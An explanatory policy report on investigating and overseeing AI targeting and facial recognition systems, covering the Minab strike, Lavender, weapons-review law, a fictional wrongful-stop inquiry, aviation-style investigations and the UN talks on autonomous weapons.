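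The Israeli army can investigate quickly when it wants to. In April 2024 its drones hit three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed seven aid workers. Four days later the army published its findings, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. It found that the drone crews had mistaken the cars for Hamas vehicles, and that information about the convoy had not reached them. Six of the seven victims were foreigners or dual nationals whose governments demanded answers, but Palestinian families seldom have a foreign government to do this for them.

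No published Israeli inquiry is known to have traced a death to a Lavender score. Investigators could close a case after finding that an officer reasonably believed a man was a militant, without checking whether that belief came from Lavender, whose scores were wrong one time in ten. The army would then have examined one decision but not the system used in thousands of others.

### Why weapons rules often miss targeting software

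Governments are supposed to identify some legal problems with weapons before a war begins. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules have required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974.

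Software such as Maven does not fire weapons, so a government can treat it as an information system and skip the Article 36 review of new weapons. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues that decision-support systems can fall within Article 36 when they shape how a force attacks, because the article covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. One objection is that armies also plan attacks with maps, email and spreadsheets, and reviewing all of them would be absurd. One possible rule is to review only software that names, scores or ranks targets. This would cover Lavender and the Gospel, as well as Maven when it recommends targets.

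The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator are "semi-autonomous" and don't need this approval. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons.

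At Minab, officers chose the coordinates for the Tomahawk missiles, so under the directive the strike was an ordinary use of force. A weapons review of the Tomahawk would also have found nothing wrong, because the missiles hit the building the military had aimed at. The mistake happened earlier, in the database and in the checks that staff thought someone or something else was doing.

American targeting doctrine requires staff at that stage to confirm that each target is lawful and that the data is current, and military lawyers take part. But a lawyer relying on an outdated entry can wrongly conclude that the target is lawful. Something similar happened in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an old map.

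If weapons reviews covered decision-support systems, an army would have to test them before use and record what they do and do not check. A single review could not guarantee that the data would still be current years later, and vendors update software far more often than manufacturers redesign missiles. Palantir added its new checks to Maven within months of the strike. A later update could weaken those checks, and under the directive neither change would need the senior approval that an autonomous weapon requires.

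## How internal investigation and outside review should work

The families in Minab can learn why missiles hit the school only if somebody investigates the strike, since even a good weapons review would not have explained it. Police forces and armies have avoided or weakened such investigations in several ways.

| How accountability fails | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody keeps a record | Draft One does not save its original draft | Software that saves each request before it returns a result |
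| Nobody reads the record | Seven British forces had no auditor for face searches | A named auditor, whose returns an outside body checks |
| The reviewer has no time | Israeli analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked | A limit on reviews per shift, set by testing operators with planted errors |
| The investigator belongs to the chain of command | US Army Central investigated a deployment it had helped to order | An investigator from another command, or from outside after a death |
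| The operator takes the blame | Pilots have stayed responsible for accidents as automation took over more of the flying | A duty to examine quotas, training and screen design before judging the operator |
| The vendor disclaims responsibility | Clearview says it only generates leads | A contract that lists what the software checks and obliges the vendor's staff to answer investigators |
| The agency withholds the report | The Pentagon has not published its Minab report | A fixed date for a first version, finished or not |
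| A finding has no consequences | British police chiefs undid a fix for biased face searches within a month | An outside body that can suspend the use until the agency corrects the fault |

No force or army is known to use all these remedies together, so it is hard to say how well the combination would work. Some would clearly fail alone. For example, an outside investigator can do little except interview people if the force has already deleted its logs. The most expensive remedy is probably giving reviewers more time for each match.

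### An inquiry into one wrongful stop

In this fictional case, a live facial recognition camera films a 51-year-old bus driver in a shopping street. The software matches him to a man wanted for assault. Two officers compare the pictures, agree with the match and handcuff him. He shows them his driver's pass, but they hold him for 40 minutes, until a fingerprint check proves he is not the wanted man.

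The officer in charge should have to report the mistake that day to the force's professional standards department, which investigates misconduct, and to an outside reviewer. Evidence can disappear quickly. The Metropolitan Police's policy, for example, is to delete each watchlist within 24 hours of a deployment. Reporting a mistake should therefore automatically stop the deletion of the watchlist, the camera image, the officers' body-camera video, the settings and the software version.

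The force should stop using the cameras until it knows the cause, because the same fault could affect the next person who walks past. It can narrow the suspension later. The reviewer should decide when the cameras go back on, since the force has an interest in resuming their use quickly.

Investigators then rerun the match, changing one thing at a time. The software sends an alert for any score of at least 0.64.

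| What investigators change | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | Yes |
| An earlier version of the software | 0.87 | Yes |
| A sharper frame from the same camera | 0.91 | Yes |
| The wanted man's passport photograph in place of the one on the watchlist | 0.38 | No |

The software had recognised the bus driver correctly. The watchlist photograph was of him, but it was filed under the wanted man's name. Police had taken it years earlier, when they arrested the driver and released him without charge. The officers could not have caught the mistake by comparing the pictures, because both showed the same person. His pass could have revealed it, as could the wanted man's age, 24, if the alert had displayed it.

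Next, investigators question the operator, her supervisor and the vendor separately, before any of them hears the others' answers. The operator says her screen showed a name and two pictures but no date of birth. The supervisor says the vendor checked the photographs when the force moved to a new custody database in June. The vendor's engineer says her import program found 212 photographs that did not match their records, and that she emailed the list to the supervisor. The force's mail server shows that the email arrived and that nobody opened the attachment. If investigators had questioned all three together, the supervisor might have changed her account when she heard about the email.

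On these facts, the supervisor bears more responsibility than the operator. The vendor gave a proper warning, though it could have designed the program to stop until somebody dealt with the list. The two officers must explain why they ignored the driver's pass, and the faulty photograph doesn't excuse that.

Investigators can also use the 212 records to find similar cases. Nine of the records are on current watchlists, and alerts from those nine have led to three earlier stops. Two of the people stopped were let go within a minute, but the third spent a night in a cell. None of the three complained, perhaps because they didn't know that software was involved.

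The force should write to all four people within two weeks, even if the inquiry is still going on. Each letter should explain what happened and how to seek compensation or complain to the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the national complaints body. The force should delete the bus driver's photograph. Within three months it should publish the cause, the number of people affected, and any recommendation it refuses to follow, though it can leave out names and tactics.

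After a death, a serious injury or a long detention, the outside body should lead the inquiry from the first day, and the force should only secure the evidence.

### What aviation investigators do differently

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, the only purpose of investigating an airliner crash is to prevent further accidents. Anyone who wants to assign blame must do so in separate proceedings. In the United States, people who sue over a crash may not use the investigators' report as evidence. Pilots, mechanics and manufacturers are likely to say more if their words cannot be used against them.

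Pilots can also report smaller mistakes before anyone gets hurt. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for this since 1976. It removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an accidental rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. A police force could offer similar terms to a facial recognition operator who reports her own mistaken match, but not to a detective who hid a facial recognition search from a judge.

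A promise of confidentiality may let a serious mistake go unpunished. Given that promise, the supervisor might admit on the first day that she never opened the email, and the force could correct the 212 records that week. But if her admission is the only evidence against her, she keeps her post, and the man who spent a night in a cell may reasonably feel cheated.

The American armed forces reduce this problem by running two investigations after a serious aircraft accident. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use what those witnesses say for discipline. A separate board gathers its own testimony without that promise and writes a report for the families and the public. Both boards receive the physical evidence and the flight data. If an army did the same after an AI-assisted strike, both teams would receive the logs, so nobody could keep a record out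 of the second investigation by mentioning it in a confidential interview. The Port Shuaiba inquiry, which did not look for wrongdoing, resembled a safety investigation with no second investigation alongside it.

Police forces also need to keep the two kinds of interview apart for legal reasons. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors cannot use statements that a force obtained by threatening an officer with dismissal. An internal investigator who orders an officer to answer too early can therefore ruin a criminal case.

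Aviation's approach may work less well for the police. A pilot's mistake can kill the pilot, which gives pilots a reason to want errors exposed, whereas an officer who arrests the wrong person is rarely put in danger. Protection from discipline also doesn't stop officers from shunning someone who reports a colleague, which most officers in Weisburd and colleagues' survey expected to happen. Such protection is better suited to honest errors in matching than to violence.

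### Proposals for the police

The most detailed British advice comes from AIPAS, a research project on AI accountability in policing and security. *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), by CENTRIC, the security research centre that ran the project, sets out 12 principles. One, "compellability", means that a force's own policies should require it to give oversight bodies the information they need, so that those bodies don't have to go to court for it. Another, impartiality, means that reviewers should not answer to the managers who bought or deployed the system, though CENTRIC concedes that complete independence inside a force is almost impossible.

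Under the guidance, every system has a named person who answers for it. Someone harmed by a decision can find out what part the AI played and ask for an impartial review with a clear timetable. The force reports each error to the developer through a formal process, which also lets the force count them.

CENTRIC also surveyed 10,114 people in the UK. Sampson, in *UK citizens say the police should be using AI*, reports that 61.3% supported police use of AI if it came with strong accountability, oversight and safeguards. Three quarters wanted compulsory accountability processes in place first, and fewer than 20% thought there was already enough accountability. Many feared that the police would blame the technology when something went wrong. The 61.3% support depended on safeguards that few respondents thought existed, so it does not show approval of current practice. Sampson works at CENTRIC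 and is a director of Facewatch, a facial recognition company.

The guidance is only advice, and most English and Welsh forces are not known to follow even the national rule on audits. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, would create an independent central body to set compulsory standards and help forces test tools against them. It draws five lessons from Britain and abroad:

- A tool must work in the setting where the police use it.
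- Human oversight must be real, and the people doing it need information and support.
- Forces must evaluate a tool both before and after they introduce it.
- There must be clear limits, and a remedy when something goes wrong.
- The public must have a part in decisions, for example through a citizens' panel.

The new body would write its standards into statutory codes, as the Forensic Science Regulator does for laboratories. That regulator can order a laboratory to stop a type of work until it complies, a kind of power missing from the oversight of police AI. JUSTICE also wants the body to coordinate innovation and procurement. This could create a conflict of interest, because officials who had helped forces buy a tool might hesitate to ban it.

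The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, has encouraged forces to take difficult questions to ethics panels. A good panel can stop a flawed system early. In 2020 the ethics committee of West Midlands Police rejected a model for predicting serious violence, after developers found a coding error that had made it look far more accurate than it was. But panels only advise, and the Avon and Somerset panel had apparently never met. Panels are also poorly equipped to investigate a wrongful stop, because they usually have no investigators and no right to see the system's logs.

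### Proposals for armed forces

Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that, before using a targeting system, states should have to prove that it lets people comply with the laws of war. AI companies mostly test their language models in controlled settings, and their safety tests do not cover international law or military decisions. A model that does well in those tests might do badly when an officer has seconds to check its output. Shoker and Dorsey therefore want tests of the whole arrangement, including the data, screens, operators, commanders and pace of work, and independent auditors to check the results.

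An army could test whether its staff catch protected sites by planting some, such as schools with an outdated military label, in a practice target list and having staff work through the list at wartime speed. To be 95% confident that staff miss fewer than one protected site in 100, the army would have to plant about 300, and staff would have to catch every one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result would apply only to similar sites and a similar pace.

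The Pentagon has reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise, which would reduce an hour-long check to less than two minutes. Shoker and Dorsey point out that this figure measures speed rather than accuracy. The Pentagon also has fewer people to run better tests, because the civilian-protection centre it set up after the Kabul strike shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

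The HALO Act, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would require the Pentagon to keep records of how it selected targets so that reviewers could examine them after an attack. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, it would also give whistleblowers confidential and anonymous ways to report misuse, and require a new review whenever an AI system's capabilities changed significantly. The new review would address vendors updating software after it was approved. But the bill is about autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it might not cover a planning tool like Maven. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in what Congress has proposed so far.

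None of this stops an army from using a system the day after a disaster, but an automatic suspension would. The army would define the trigger in advance, such as a strike on a school or hospital, or credible evidence of ten civilian deaths. Armed forces already do something similar when their own people die. After a V-22 Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight American airmen, the US military grounded the whole fleet for three months.

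After Minab, Central Command could have stopped strikes on each fixed site until someone had compared its database entry with recent images, without suspending all of Maven. Central Command hit about 4,500 more targets in the next 11 days, so the check would have been a lot of work, but any of those sites could have had an outdated label.

An automatic suspension rule has two weaknesses. A commander who will lose a useful tool after ten deaths has a reason to report fewer, and an enemy could fake an atrocity to get the system switched off. Someone outside the command should therefore decide whether the evidence meets the threshold, and the suspension should lapse after a few days unless that person confirms it.

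### The powers a reviewer needs

An outside reviewer needs to see secret material and to choose which records to examine. Britain already allows this for surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has inspectors who examine secret warrants and records at the intelligence agencies and police forces. Where a force cannot share information widely, CENTRIC recommends independent assessors with security clearance. In the United States, the defense secretary can block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but Congress must be told within 30 days. A similar rule would suit AI reviews, because a minister could still protect a real secret but would have to inform the legislature.

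The reviewer also needs the authority to stop a particular use of a system. For police systems, the reviewer could suspend the use for up to 14 days without a court order, and the force could appeal the suspension. An outsider should probably not be able to switch off a military system during a battle, so a defence minister could have the power to overrule the reviewer, provided the minister does so in writing and sends the reasons to parliament.

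A lack of money can undermine both powers. New York's police inspector general lost nearly three quarters of the office's staff between 2017 and May 2026, though its legal authority did not change. One solution is to give the reviewer a fixed share of what the agency spends on AI, so that oversight grows with use. The share would have to be fairly large. Detroit's police had spent $2.4 million on facial recognition by 2022, and five percent of that is $120,000, perhaps enough for one auditor for a year. Reviewers also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

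The deadline for publication should run from the day of the harm, so the agency can't postpone it by calling the investigation unfinished. Under Annex 13, aviation investigators must send a preliminary report within 30 days. If they can't publish the final report within a year, they must make a public statement on each anniversary of the accident. On that timetable, the Pentagon would have had to send a preliminary report on Minab by the end of March 2026.

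Legislators can fill some of these gaps by questioning officials. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what to ask about AI targeting and the protections for civilians. But a committee without the records cannot easily tell whether the answers are true.

### Objections from police forces and armies

Commanders value AI mainly for its speed. Admiral Cooper of Central Command has said that it helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and an army that stops to investigate may lose that advantage. However, most review happens after a strike and does not delay it. Checks before a strike can depend on the target. A mobile missile launcher may be in view for only a few minutes, but a building that has been on a list for ten years can wait for a new satellite image. The concern about delay is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where a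 few seconds can cost lives, so a suspension should exempt that use. Critics at a Washington hearing in September had the opposite worry, that targeting may already be too fast for humans to check (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Each extra person with access to secret material could leak it, so secrecy is a fair concern. But the Pentagon's secrecy over Minab did not prevent leaks, and only made the leaked information harder to check. Investigators can often protect a vendor's secrets by rerunning a case on the vendor's machines without copying the code.

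The staff time needed depends on how many cases get a full inquiry. If the bus driver's case took 150 hours and a large force had 25 such cases a year, it would need 3,750 hours, or a little over two full-time investigators. A force could reserve full inquiries for arrests, injuries and repeated errors, and spend an hour or two on a stop that ended with an apology after a minute. It would still have to log the short cases, because several small errors may have the same cause.

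The concern that review will make operators too cautious is harder to answer. An operator who expects an inquiry after every wrong match, but none after a missed one, will protect herself by rejecting doubtful matches, and some burglars will not be caught. CENTRIC wants forces to list the decision not to use AI as a separate risk. Reviewers could apply the same idea to individual cases by sampling the matches that operators rejected and checking how many were correct. Some caution is useful. West Fargo's detectives held back on the same match that led Fargo's police to seek Angela Lipps's arrest. But there is little evidence on how far stricter review would reduce the number of crimes that police solve, so a force that introduces it should measure the effect.

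### Where the international talks stand

An army may also resist strict rules because its enemies do not have them, which is one argument for an international agreement. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 its review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

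About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. Because a single state can block a consensus, some observers want to be ready to move the talks elsewhere. Supporters of a landmine ban moved their talks in the 1990s and got a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

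The experts can build on a non-binding text from an earlier round of talks, dated September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair of those talks says that the text includes measures on responsibility and accountability. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, stated that nobody can transfer accountability to machines. It would have required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations of the laws of war, but it did not require outside review or publication. If a state decided that a strike was an honest mistake and therefore no violation, it might not have had to investigate.

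In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group's final text mentions none of these qualities, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. A state could therefore follow the text and still leave investigators unable to reconstruct why a weapon attacked a particular target. A United Nations transcript shows that Turkey also put on record its view that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

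The ICRC also wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. For example, a bus that carried soldiers in the morning might carry commuters in the afternoon. The school in Minab had also changed from military to civilian use, though over a period of years.

Even a binding treaty of this kind would probably not apply to Minab or Lavender, because the talks cover autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems. Broader efforts to govern military AI have less support from the major powers. About a third of the countries at a February 2026 summit signed a declaration on the use of AI in war, but the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).
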